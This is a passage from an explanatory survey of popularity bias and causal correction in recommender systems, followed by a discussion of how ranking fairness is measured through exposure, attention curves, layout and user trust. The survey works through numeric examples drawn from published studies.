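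- Rank → clicks. People trust an item more because it is near the top.
- Clicks → popularity. Today's clicks raise tomorrow's count, which closes the loop.

An item's popularity depends partly on its quality, through earlier clicks. Popularity is also a confounder, meaning a common cause of two things an analyst wants to relate. It influences both which items people see and whether they click them, so simply comparing clicks exaggerates how well popular items match users' tastes.

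Correcting for only position or only popularity leaves the other effect in the data. Suppose a service shows two songs 1,000 times each, and 30% of users would like each song. Everyone looks at song A, which is in first place, and half look at song B, which is in second. The service also displays a large play count for song A, which makes people who look at it 1.5 times as likely to click.

| | Song A | Song B |
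|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 450 | 150 |
| Corrected for position only | 450 | 300 |
| Corrected for popularity only | 300 | 150 |
| Corrected for both | 300 | 300 |

Swapping the songs would show the effect of position but not of the play count, because each song keeps its count when it moves. The service could measure the effect of the count by hiding it from a random half of users and leaving the order unchanged. That test would still not measure conformity that has other causes, such as when people play songs because their friends do.

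Most analysts have only logged data. Three methods are meant to separate popularity from users' taste without an experiment, but none of them includes rank in its causal graph.

### Splitting a click into interest and conformity

Suppose Ana plays an obscure folk record but not this month's biggest hit. Conformity would have led her to the hit, so her choice is good evidence that she likes the folk record better. If she had played the hit and not the folk record, we would learn less, because either taste or conformity could explain that choice. *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that when one cause can't account for an outcome, the other becomes more likely.

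Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, turned this reasoning into a method called DICE. It gives every pair of user and item two scores and adds them together:

click score = interest score + conformity score

For Ana's choice, the method assumes that

1. the folk record has the higher total, because she played it;
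2. the hit has the higher conformity score, because it is more popular;
3. the folk record must therefore have the higher interest score.

If she had played the hit instead, only the statements about the total and the conformity score would be available. The program trains the interest scores on choices like Ana's, and the conformity and total scores on all choices. It minimizes

L = L(click) + α[L(interest) + L(conformity)] + βL(discrepancy)

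The first three terms each penalize putting a pair of items in the wrong order. The last term pushes the two sets of scores to carry different information. Zheng and colleagues set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

DICE was tested on film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix, using only five-star ratings. The test ratings were sampled so that every film had a roughly equal chance of appearing. On MovieLens, the top 20 recommendations from DICE included 16.3% of each user's test films on average, compared with 12.9% for matrix factorization alone and 14.1% for the best method that gave popular films less weight. On Netflix, DICE scored 12.6% and matrix factorization 11.2%.

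The method assumes that conformity always draws people more strongly to a more popular item. If a film is popular because it is good, DICE counts part of its quality as conformity. The reasoning about Ana also assumes that she saw the hit and passed it over, but the program picks unplayed items from the catalogue without checking whether the service displayed them. If the hit was at rank 40 and the folk record at rank 1, she may have chosen the folk record only because she never saw the hit.

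### Averaging over popularity levels

Another approach compares items as if they had all been equally popular. Suppose two films suit a user equally well. The user clicks either of them 30% of the time when it is in fashion and 10% of the time when it isn't, but the service showed film A mostly while it was in fashion.

| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of showings while in fashion | 80% | 20% |
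| Observed click rate | 26% | 14% |
| Click rate with half of showings in fashion | 20% | 20% |

The last row gives both films the same mix of popularity levels, and the difference disappears. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Intervention for Leveraging Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, call this popularity deconfounding and write it as

P(click | do(user, item)) = Σ P(click | user, item, z) × P(z)

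Here z is a popularity level, and the sum runs over all levels. "Do" means the formula estimates what would happen if the service showed the item regardless of its popularity. An ordinary recommender in effect uses P(z | item) instead of P(z), so popular items keep their advantage.

Zhang and colleagues divided each dataset into ten periods. They assumed that the chance of a click is proportional to the match between user and item, multiplied by m^γ, where m is the item's share of all clicks in that period and γ sets the strength of conformity. After training, averaging m^γ over all popularity levels gives the same constant for every item, so the program can drop it and rank by the match alone. A second version deliberately adds popularity back, using a forecast of each item's popularity in the next period.

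They trained on the first nine periods and tested on the last. The table shows the average percentage of a user's later choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations. Kwai and Tencent are short-video services, and Douban is a Chinese review site with film ratings.

| Method | Kwai | Douban | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular recent items for everyone | 0.74% | 3.98% | 3.60% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54% | 2.74% | 5.53% |
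| DICE | 0.53% | 2.73% | 5.16% |
| Popularity deconfounding | 1.43% | 4.53% | 7.15% |
| Deconfounding plus forecast popularity | 2.88% | 5.65% | 13.98% |

DICE did no better than matrix factorization when tested on real future clicks, although it had clearly outperformed it on test data with equal numbers of popular and obscure films. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, since future clicks still favour popular items. On Kwai and Douban, even showing everyone the same list of recent hits worked better than ordinary personalized recommendations.

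Deconfounding removes all the bias only if popularity is the sole common cause of what people see and what they click. If a service promotes a film on its front page during an advertising campaign, the campaign is another common cause. The method also needs items whose popularity changes. When the researchers gave each item a single popularity value for the entire training period, the results were far worse. Click models have the same difficulty with items that never change rank.

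### Subtracting what popularity alone predicts

Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, ask what score an item would get if the recommender knew nothing about how well it suited the user, and subtract that score. During training, the full score is

score = match × item factor × user factor

The item factor is higher for popular items, and the user factor is higher for people who click a lot. Separate penalties train each factor to predict clicks by itself. When making recommendations, the program replaces the match with a constant c and subtracts the result, which leaves

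(match − c) × item factor × user factor

Suppose a user's match score is 3 for a phone and 4 for a basketball, the item factors are 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, and the user factor is 1. Before the subtraction, the phone ranks first, with a score of 2.7 to the basketball's 2.4. Subtracting with c = 2 moves the basketball to first, 1.2 to 0.9.

Subtracting c doesn't fully remove the effect of popularity, however. If two items both have a match of 3 and the same item factors as before, the more popular one still wins by 0.9 to 0.6 when c = 2, but loses by −0.9 to −0.6 when c = 4. The effect disappears only when c equals the match, which varies by user and item, so the researchers chose c by trying different values.

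They tested the method on five datasets: two from news sites, one of film ratings, and one each from Yelp and Gowalla. As with DICE, the test data gave every item an equal chance. The share of users with at least one correct recommendation in the top 20 was on average 153% higher than with matrix factorization. Much of this average comes from the news site Globo, where the share rose from 2.0% to 11.2%. On the other news site, Adressa, it rose from 11.1% to 14.0%.

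On Adressa, the method recommended the most popular articles less often but got them to the right readers more often. This is encouraging, because only demoting popular articles would have lost those readers. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored other causes of clicks, including quality. A well-written article has a high item factor because of its quality, and the method subtracts that advantage as if it were bias.

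### Should a recommender remove popularity at all?

Popularity comes partly from quality and partly from copying and placement. Testing on equal numbers of popular and obscure items favours methods that ignore popularity altogether, while testing on future clicks favours methods that use it, whatever its source. Neither test measures whether people liked what they got.

In *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that more popular items had higher average ratings on many of the datasets they examined, which suggests that popularity partly reflects quality. But many individual items received lower ratings at times when they were especially popular. The researchers took this as a sign of conformity, with people choosing films that were fashionable but didn't suit them.

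Their method, TIDE, assumes that an item's quality stays constant and that conformity depends on recent clicks. The score is

tanh(quality + conformity) × match

where tanh is a function that levels off at 1, and the match is always positive. The conformity term adds up past clicks on the item, with less weight for older ones. After training, the program sets conformity to zero and keeps quality.

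Zhao and colleagues tested several methods on later clicks and on later ratings. For ratings, each method ranked the films that a user went on to rate, and the score is the share of its top three that the user rated highly. These are the results for Douban:

| Method | Later clicks found in top 20 | Top three rated highly |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| Popularity deconfounding | 3.5% | 42.5% |
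| Deconfounding plus forecast popularity | 4.0% | 42.2% |
| TIDE with quality and conformity | 4.2% | 39.2% |
| TIDE with quality only | not reported | 46.5% |

The methods that were better at predicting clicks were worse at predicting what people would like. But adding forecast popularity to deconfounding slightly improved both predictions on a dataset of CDs from Amazon. The quality-only version of TIDE had the highest share of well-rated items on all three datasets, though its lead on data from the review site Ciao was tiny. The evidence therefore favours keeping the part of popularity that comes from quality, if an analyst can identify it.

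TIDE identifies quality only roughly. The rank correlation between its quality scores and average ratings was 0.13 on Douban, 0.10 on Amazon and 0.08 on Ciao, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Raw popularity did worse, with a correlation of 0.04 on Douban and negative correlations on the other two. The assumption that lasting popularity means quality also fails if a shop has kept the same product in first place for years, because its steady clicks are partly due to position bias. Lower ratings at the height of an item's popularity may also occur because fans tend to arrive first, followed by a broader, less enthusiastic audience.

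### People whose taste for hits changes

The right amount of correction may differ between users and change over time. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures each user's preference for popular items as the share of their recent clicks that went to the most popular fifth. On Douban, 18,459 users went from choosing popular films infrequently to choosing them frequently, 14,709 moved the other way, and only about a third of users stayed in the same category.

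Their method is similar to TIDE, but it makes conformity depend on the gap between a user's taste for hits and an item's current popularity, and it forecasts both. With one of the two underlying recommenders they tried, the top 20 included 5.1% of users' later choices on Douban, compared with 4.8% for TIDE. Setting every item's popularity to the average when making recommendations cut performance by 41%. That is a strong reason for a company that wants clicks to keep using popularity, but the test counted only future clicks, so it doesn't show that users would have been less satisfied without it.

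An auditor shouldn't use this method's quality scores as a measure of merit. During training, the method penalizes any pair of items in which the one with more clicks over the whole period has the lower quality score. In the music experiment, the same song could be a hit in one world and ordinary in another, so such a rule would have given it a different quality score in each.

### Listeners who leave

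A feedback loop can also change who uses the service. If the recommendations suit mainstream listeners better, niche listeners may visit less often. The program then has less data about them, so its recommendations for them get worse.

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed this process mathematically in *Stay or Stray*. In their model, a recommender has to predict from each visitor's features whether the visitor is mainstream or niche. A correct prediction makes people in the visitor's group more likely to return, and a wrong one makes them less likely to. The recommender learns from every visit, so it adapts much faster than people change their habits.

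They proved that the two groups can't both shrink to nothing. But if mainstream users make up more than a certain share of all users, the system moves towards keeping them and losing niche users. This threshold depends on how easily the recommender can tell the groups apart. In one simulation it was 35%, and niche users left when the groups were equal in size but stayed when mainstream users made up 25%. If the groups' features are different enough, both groups stay.

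The threshold can also change over time. In another simulation with equal groups, it started at 53%, and both groups began to visit more often. It then fell to 49%, just below the mainstream share, and the niche users started to leave. A company that checked only the early figures would have concluded that the recommender suited everyone.

The researchers also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music went 30 days without using the service, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. This fits the model, but the listeners may have left for other reasons, such as a poor selection of niche music. The model also reduces tastes to two kinds, though most listeners have some of each.

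### New items that resemble old hits

Meehan and Pauwels (2025), in *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation*, found that popularity bias affects even new items, which have no clicks, play count or past rank. They studied programs that use a new item's text and images to predict the vector (list of numbers) that an existing recommender would have assigned to it. The existing recommender favours popular items, and the programs learn to favour new items that resemble popular ones.

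In a test with 12,601 new electronics products from Amazon, one recommendation program gave 27.6% of all top-20 places to 50 products. Another 1,326 never appeared in anyone's top 20. The program's predictions of popularity were often wrong, and some products received tens of thousands of places although only a handful of users were interested in them.

Popular items tend to have longer vectors, and a longer vector raises an item's score for every user whose tastes match it even slightly. Meehan and Pauwels therefore moved the length of each new item's vector closer to the average:

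new length = average + (old length − average) / (1 + α)

If the average length is 2 and α is 2, the adjustment shortens a vector of length 5 to 3 and lengthens one of length 1 to 1.67. In the electronics test, the adjustment cut the top 50 products' share of places from 27.6% to 13.6% and the number of products that never appeared from 1,326 to 6. The top 20 included 3.6% of the products that users had chosen, down from 3.8%. For clothing and short videos, accuracy hardly changed.

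Reducing popularity bias may lower accuracy less for new items than for established ones, because an established hit is a safe guess. The program promotes a new item only because it resembles a hit, so replacing it with another item often doesn't reduce accuracy.

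## Measuring whether exposure is shared fairly

To judge whether a ranking treats providers fairly, an auditor has to estimate how it divides users' attention among them and compare that division with a standard. The result depends on which standard the auditor chooses and how much attention they assume each rank gets.

### Turning ranks into exposure

An attention curve gives each rank k a weight vₖ, which represents the attention an item there receives. If the service always uses the same order, an item's exposure is the weight of its rank. If the order varies between searches, exposure is an average:

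Exposure(i) = Σₖ P(item i is at rank k) × vₖ

A group's exposure is the average for its members.

Singh and Joachims illustrate this with six applicants for a software engineering job, three men (group A) and three women (group B). They model attention at rank k as vₖ = 1/log₂(k + 1), the same logarithmic discount that discounted cumulative gain uses.

| Rank | Group | Relevance | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
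| 1 | A | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | A | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | B | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | B | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | B | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The average exposure is 0.71 for group A and 0.39 for group B. The women are only 0.03 less relevant on average, but they get 45% less exposure. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30%, which doesn't match their own curve.)

### Equal exposure

The simplest standard is that both groups should have the same average exposure:

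Exposure(A) = Exposure(B)

Here that means 0.55 for each group. No fixed order of the six achieves this, because the group with first place always gets more exposure. A service could meet the standard by showing the men first to half of the employers and the women first to the other half.

On an almost identical list, Singh and Joachims found that the best ranking with equal exposure was only 0.4% less useful to employers, with usefulness measured as relevance weighted by attention. The loss is small because the applicants are nearly equal. If the men's relevance were 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80 and the women's 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would still give half of the attention to applicants whom hardly any employer wants, and the list would be about a fifth less useful.

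Equal exposure is a poor general rule for a service that people use to find something. It is easier to defend when nobody can estimate relevance reliably. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) recommends it when an analyst suspects that a ranking is biased but can't confidently correct it, or when there is no query for the items to be relevant to, as with a list of election candidates on an information site.

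### Exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims' alternative ties exposure to merit, which they take to be relevance:

Exposure(A) / Merit(A) = Exposure(B) / Merit(B)

For the six applicants, exposure divided by merit is 0.71/0.79 = 0.90 for the men (group A) and 0.39/0.76 = 0.51 for the other group, so the men get 1.75 times as much exposure per unit of merit. Dividing exposure in proportion to merit would give the men 0.56 and the other group 0.54. The service could achieve this by putting the men first in about 53% of searches.

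Rankings can satisfy the rule for groups and still treat individuals unequally. If the order within each group never changes, the first man has an exposure of 0.73 and the third has 0.43, although their relevance is close, at 0.80 and 0.78. An auditor can apply the rule to individuals by treating each applicant as a group of one.

Exact proportionality is sometimes impossible. If two applicants have relevance 1 and 0.1, the first should get ten times as much exposure. With the logarithmic curve, even permanent first place gives only 1.6 times as much, because the other applicant has to go somewhere. Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, therefore limit only the exposure of the more deserving item. If item i has at least as much merit as item j, they require

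Exposure(i) / Merit(i) ≤ Exposure(j) / Merit(j)

The two unequal applicants now pass, and the original six still fail. The ratio is also undefined for items with no relevance, as *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) points out. Comparing Exposure(A) × Merit(B) with Exposure(B) × Merit(A) avoids the division.

It is less clear why exposure should be proportional to merit. The 2019 paper allows merit to be relevance, its square or its square root. For applicants with relevance 0.8 and 0.4, those choices imply exposure ratios of 2, 4 and 1.4. Saito and Joachims (2022) object in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division* that nobody has given a principled reason for any of them. The best reply is that every ranking divides exposure somehow. Sorting by relevance leaves the division to the attention curve, whereas people can dispute a stated rule.

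### When the estimate of merit is biased

In a footnote, Singh and Joachims mention that the men's small advantage could come from 3% of employers being biased against women. Because relevance depends on what employers want, this prejudice lowers women's measured merit. Correcting clicks for position doesn't remove the prejudice, because the correction recovers what employers would have chosen without position bias.

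Using uncorrected clicks to measure merit makes the problem worse, because clicks that come from a high rank then count as merit, as they did for lamp A. If employers click on every relevant applicant they examine, the men get 1.82 times as much exposure as the women but 1.89 times as many clicks, so the men would seem to get slightly too little exposure.

In *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking*, Balagopalan, Jacobs and Biega (2023) argue that relevance scores should be credible, consistent, stable, comparable and available for every item if they are used to measure what providers deserve. In simulations, relevance inferred from clicks did not meet the last two criteria. Clicks come mostly from the top of the list, so many items have no accurate score. The scores may also be unsuitable for proportional comparisons. A ranker that scores two applicants 0.80 and 0.40 instead of 0.80 and 0.76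 still puts them in the right order, but a rule that allocates exposure in proportion to score would give the first applicant twice as much as the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues also ask whose interests a measure of merit should reflect. An employer may value an applicant who will stay for years, while the applicant values being seen by employers who are likely to make an offer, and one relevance score can't represent both interests.

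Estimates can also be less certain for one group than for another. Suppose half of the men and half of the women are suitable, but the service has useful information only about the men. It scores suitable men 0.9, unsuitable men 0.1 and all women 0.5. Sorting by score puts every suitable man above every suitable woman. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) studies this problem. In one of its examples, both groups were expected to have the same number of relevant candidates, but a method that guarantees a minimum presence for the group with less certain estimates still selected far fewer of that group's relevant candidates.

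Proportional exposure for groups works better in this case. Both groups have an average score of 0.5, so the rule requires equal exposure. However, it can't direct the women's share to the suitable women, because the service doesn't know which women are suitable.

Biega and colleagues defend predicted relevance as the best evidence available, which is reasonable for holiday flats with hundreds of reviews. For job applicants, an auditor should also report the results for equal exposure. If a ranking passes only the proportional test, its fairness depends entirely on the difference in estimated merit, and the auditor needs to find out where that difference came from.

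### Balancing attention over many searches

Six people can't share first place in one search, but they can take turns. Biega and colleagues therefore add up each item's attention (aᵢ) and relevance (rᵢ) over a series of rankings and require the same ratio for every item:

Σ aᵢ / Σ rᵢ = Σ aⱼ / Σ rⱼ for all items i and j

To measure departures from this, they scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to 1 in every ranking. If Aᵢ and Rᵢ are an item's totals over the series,

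unfairness = Σᵢ |Aᵢ − Rᵢ|

After six searches in the original order, the applicants' unfairness score is 1.82 with the logarithmic curve. If the service rotates the list so that everyone occupies each rank once, the score is 0.12. The remaining unfairness arises because rotation gives everyone equal attention even though their relevance scores differ slightly.

Whether exposure appears fair depends on how long the audit lasts. In one simulation, where all items were equally relevant and only first place got any attention, unfairness returned to zero only after each item had been first once. Biega and colleagues' data for Geneva contain 1,728 Airbnb listings, so a full rotation there would take 1,728 searches. An audit that stopped after 200 would show that most hosts had received no attention. The audit period should also suit the people affected, since a host who needs to pay this month's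 rent gains little from being ranked first next year.

Another choice is whether to total exposure and merit for each listing or for each company. If they are totaled by company, merit adds up across a company's listings, so a large company is entitled to more exposure than a small one. Biega and colleagues treat the fairness of this as a policy question.

### Expected exposure

If attention is added up across different searches, a service could compensate an accountant for low positions in searches for accountants by showing that person to people who need a plumber. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* by measuring exposure separately for each query, averaged over the orders the service might show. They propose that items with the same grade of relevance should have the same expected exposure.

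They compare the service with an ideal ranker that puts higher grades above lower ones and orders the items within each grade at random. An item's target exposure εᵢ* is the average attention over the ranks that its grade would occupy. If εᵢ is its actual expected exposure,

loss = Σ (εᵢ − εᵢ*)² = Σ εᵢ² − 2Σ εᵢεᵢ* + Σ (εᵢ*)²

The first term, disparity, is lowest when exposure is spread evenly. The sum in the middle term grows as relevant items get more exposure. The last term is fixed for a given query. Reporting the first two terms separately is useful because a completely random order has the lowest disparity but gives users a poor list.

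Suppose half of the users who reach each rank continue to the next, as in Diaz and colleagues' experiments. If all six applicants have the same grade, each has a target of

(1 − 0.5⁶) / (6 × 0.5) = 0.328

and the original fixed order has a loss of 0.69. But if every difference of 0.01 counts as a separate grade, the ideal ranker always uses the original order, so the loss is zero. Rounding relevance to one decimal place or two therefore determines whether the ranking is unfair. The grades should be no finer than the estimates can support.

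### Exposure to people who aren't interested

A job applicant doesn't benefit from being seen by employers who would never hire them. Saito and Joachims describe a service that mostly shows men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones, but could still fully satisfy a fairness rule based on exposure.

They also give an example with two users (say, employers) and two items (say, applicants), in which only first place gets attention.

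| | Relevance to employer 1 | Relevance to employer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Applicant Y | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Proportional exposure requires X to have 1.3 first places and Y to have 0.7. The ordering most useful to employers puts X first every time for employer 1 and 30% of the time for employer 2. Y then reaches an interested employer 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 times on average. In a random order, the figure would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35, so Y is worse off under proportional exposure despite receiving exactly the exposure that the rule requires.

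Saito and Joachims propose two standards that don't need a formula linking exposure to merit. First, no item should do worse than it would in a random order. Second, no item should do better if given another item's positions. Economists call this second standard envy-freeness. The ranking fails both standards for Y, which would get 1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.42 interested employers in X's positions.

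Singh and Joachims proposed a rule that ties a group's click rate, rather than its exposure, to its relevance. The rule doesn't work for individual items. If clicks equal exposure multiplied by relevance, and clicks must be proportional to relevance, every item needs the same exposure, so the order must be random.

Measuring benefits to providers is better in principle, but it requires accurate relevance estimates for each user. An auditor outside the company can measure exposure more easily. A large gap in exposure between similar providers is still good evidence of a problem, though equal exposure is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

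### One ranking, opposite verdicts

All these standards depend on the attention curve. The next table shows group A's exposure divided by group B's for the original order, AAABBB, and for BAAABB, which moves the most relevant woman to the top.

| Attention curve | AAABBB | BAAABB |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% at each rank | 2.0 | 1.12 |
| Logarithmic | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 1/k | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Halves at each rank | 8.0 | 0.80 |

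In the original order, every man is above every woman, so the men always have more exposure and the attention curve changes only the size of the gap. In the second order, the curve also determines which group has more exposure. If attention halves at each rank, first place is worth more than the next three together, so the women come out ahead. If attention falls by 20% at each rank, the men's three places near the top are worth more than first place, and the men come out ahead.

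Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues found the same reversal in real data (*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, 2019). In a Google search for "medicare reform", almost all the results came from sources that Democrats tend to share, but the first came from a strongly conservative outlet. The page therefore leans left if people read most of it, but right if they read only the top. The results for "obamacare continue" had the opposite pattern.

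They also collected 672 lists of 100 profiles from a dating service. White people ranked first in 54% of the lists but made up 48% of the profiles shown. With the steepest attention curves, more lists disadvantaged Black users than other users. If people looked at 30% to 45% of the profiles, more lists gave Black users extra attention. The researchers used software to guess race from photographs, and they present the results as a demonstration, not an audit.

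Their method searches for an attention curve that would give each group a share of attention equal to its share of the list, then checks whether real users' attention follows that curve. They tested it on 412 lists from a site where recruiters search for candidates, using geometric curves, in which attention falls by the same percentage at each rank. For 8% of the lists, no geometric curve brought the shares of attention going to men and women within one standard error of their shares of the list. When they allowed two standard errors, every list had a curve that met the test.

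If the attention curve gives every position equal weight, any order passes. A pass therefore means little until someone has checked the curve against users' behaviour. The method also considers only the people on the list, so it won't detect that a service left out most of the qualified women.

### Choosing the curve from data

Many researchers use the logarithmic curve from discounted cumulative gain because it is standard in search evaluation, but it describes attention poorly on long lists. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that on a list of 100 results, it assigns more attention to the last eight combined than to the first. The curve also has no parameter to adjust for different services. It falls the most slowly of the curves reviewed in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026), so it will tend to make a list like AAABBB look less unequal than the others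 would.

A company can estimate how likely users are to examine each rank by shuffling or swapping results on its own service, and use those estimates in place of the assumed curve. The estimates may also include the effect of users' trust in the top results, which gives the top ranks a second advantage besides being seen more often.

An outside auditor rarely has access to such data. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggest assuming a geometric curve and estimating its steepness from a small user study. In their example, 16 people look at an average of 27 results, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 33. This implies that 3% to 5% of the users who reach any given rank stop there. For the six applicants, group A's exposure would then be only 10% to 16% higher than group B's, because a recruiter who reads 27 profiles will see all six applicants whatever their order.

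The attention a result gets can also depend on the items above it, as in the cascade model, where users stop at the first relevant result. Only 20% of employers would then get past the first applicant, 4% past the second and under 1% past the third. Group A would get about 105 times as much exposure as group B. This model is unlikely to fit recruiters, who usually want a shortlist, but it could plausibly fit someone booking a plumber in a hurry.

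When several attention curves are plausible given the data, the auditor should calculate the fairness result under each one. If the results agree, the exact curve doesn't matter much. If they disagree, measuring attention better is more useful than making the fairness formula more elaborate.

### Grids and items that stand out

The same ranking can produce different exposure on a laptop and a phone. Suppose a site shows the six applicants in a grid, people pay equal attention to everyone in a row, and attention halves from one row to the next. With three columns, the men fill the top row and the women fill the second, so the men get twice as much exposure as the women. With two columns, one man moves down to the second row and two women move to the third, so the men get 2.5 times as much. In a single column, the men get 8 times as much.

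Raj and Ekstrand (2023), in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems*, tested how layout affects fairness scores, using book recommendations for 5,000 users and grouping the books' authors into women and men. They compared a vertical list with a five-column grid, using browsing models in which people skip rows or lose interest more slowly than in a list. The fairness scores changed with the layout and the browsing model, and sometimes the ranking of the four recommenders by those scores changed too. A list adjusted to be fair in a single column could look unfair in a grid.

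The researchers also reduced the grid from ten columns to three. Moving the books that no longer fit to the next row changed one of the two fairness measures considerably, while cutting them off had less effect for most recommenders. An audit should therefore cover the main screen sizes separately and weight the results by how many people use each. The browsing models came from earlier research on other sites, so the experiment shows that layout can matter but not how much exposure real authors gained or lost.

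When an item stands out, like the phone with sales tags in Sarvi and colleagues' experiment, no exposure curve based on rank alone applies to that list. Heuss, Sarvi and de Rijke (2022) argue in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* that if a service sometimes shows such lists, nobody can determine whether its overall policy is fair. They propose showing these lists less often.

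An inaccurate attention curve distorts estimates of merit as well as exposure. If an item gets more attention than the curve predicts, the usual correction for position will overestimate its relevance, and the item will then seem to deserve more exposure.

An auditor who can't change the lists can still calculate limits on the gap in attention. Suppose the highest-ranked woman, in fourth place, has an unusual photograph, and her attention could be anywhere from the normal 0.43 to the 1.00 of first place. If the others' attention doesn't change, the ratio of men's attention to women's is between 1.2 and 1.8. The men are ahead throughout that range, so the auditor can report the direction of the gap without knowing its exact size.

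### Measures that rank systems differently

Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, applied many of these measures to the same data, from four book recommenders and three sets of academic search systems. The measures often ranked the systems' fairness differently, and pairs of measures that gave similar rankings in one experiment often gave different ones in another. Some of these differences are expected because equal exposure and proportional exposure are different goals. Raj and Ekstrand could not identify which design choices caused the rest.

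Ratio-based measures can become infinite when a search returns nothing relevant from one group, which happens regularly in real data. Raj and Ekstrand prefer the expected exposure measures, partly because they also allow more than two groups and uncertain group membership. Missing relevance judgements are harder to deal with. Researchers usually count an unjudged book as irrelevant, which understates the merit of authors whose books few people have rated, and these are often the authors who matter most in an audit of popularity bias.

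A single measure can rank the same methods differently depending on its settings. The generalized entropy index summarizes how unequally exposure is distributed, and has a setting that controls which part of the distribution counts most. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) compared several methods for making recommendations fairer and found that some changed rank when this setting was changed. Methods with similar scores at one setting could differ considerably when the index gave more weight to the least exposed providers. An auditor who is mainly worried about newcomers with almost no exposure should choose a setting that gives those providers more weight, and should do so before seeing how the methods score.

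## How trust in the top results changes the fairness verdict

Exposure measures how many people look at an item but not how they judge it. If users trust the ranking, a look at an item is more likely to lead to a click at rank 1 than at rank 3, so two providers can have equal exposure and unequal chances of a click.

### What a look is worth at each rank

In the earlier example, a service always shows the same two items at ranks 1 and 3. All users look at the item at rank 1, and a third look at the item at rank 3. Users click 35% of the irrelevant items they examine at rank 1 and 11.7% at rank 3. Vardasbi and colleagues chose these settings to test click corrections and did not apply them to fairness, so the arithmetic here is an illustration, not a published finding.

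| Relevance of both items | Looks, rank 1 to rank 3 | Clicks, rank 1 to rank 3 | Clicks per look, rank 1 to rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 3 to 1 | 3.7 to 1 | 1.24 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 1.02 to 1 |

An exposure measure puts the advantage of first place at 3 to 1 in every case. This is nearly right for two excellent items but too low for weaker ones, because trust in the top results helps weaker items most.

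The error can hide a real inequality. Suppose a service puts item X first in a third of searches and leaves it off the list in the rest, while item Y is third every time. Both have an exposure of 0.33 per search, so they pass a test of equal exposure. If both have relevance 0.5, X gets 222 clicks per 1,000 searches and Y gets 179. If neither is relevant to anyone, X gets 117 and Y gets 39. The problem disappears when both items appear at each rank equally often, because trust then helps them equally.

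Extra clicks don't always benefit the provider. At rank 1, 26% of the clicks on an item with relevance 0.5 come from users who don't find it relevant, compared with 11% at rank 3. A hotel gains little from a visitor who leaves without booking, but a website that earns money from page views benefits from every click, and so does a job applicant if the click is an invitation to an interview. An auditor should therefore find out what providers gain from a click before treating a gap in clicks as a gap in benefit.

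### Merit scores that contain the old ranking

Trust also distorts estimates of merit that come from clicks. If the analyst corrects the clicks for position but not for trust, the incumbent scores 0.665 and the equally good item scores 0.538. A proportional rule then gives the incumbent 24% more exposure, so the service would put it first in 61% of searches instead of half.

With the higher trust level that Vardasbi and colleagues simulated (65% instead of 35% at rank 1), the incumbent would get 39% more exposure.

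If the service follows the proportional rule and re-estimates merit from new clicks alone, the incumbent's lead drops to about 5% in the next round, because both items have now spent time at both ranks. If the service sorts by score instead, the incumbent stays first and its lead never shrinks.

The problem is worse when both items are useless. The position-only correction scores them 0.35 and 0.117, a ratio of three to one, and permanent first place also brings three times as much exposure as permanent third place. The fixed order therefore passes the proportional test, and each new batch of clicks gives the same result. The ratios match exactly only because attention and trust fall at the same rate in this simulation, but a milder version of the problem can occur wherever both decline down the list.

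### When users underrate a group

Users may also judge some providers less favourably because of the group they belong to. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, model this by multiplying relevance by a group factor:

P(user finds the item attractive) = β × relevance

Here β (unrelated to the βₖ in the trust formula) is 1 for most items and below 1 for the underrated group. With β = 0.8, the group gets a fifth fewer clicks at every rank than it otherwise would.

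Their example has four job applicants, two from each group. The groups are equally relevant on average and get almost equal exposure, but employers click on one group more often. A service that measures merit by clicks will therefore give the favoured group more exposure by moving one of its members up. This makes the ranking less fair relative to the applicants' true relevance, although it looks fairer when merit is measured by clicks.

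This bias compounds the effect of trust. Suppose the item at rank 3 belongs to a group with β = 0.8 and the two effects multiply. Its position-corrected score then falls from 0.538 to 0.431. The proportional rule now gives the incumbent 54% more exposure, even though the two items are equally relevant.

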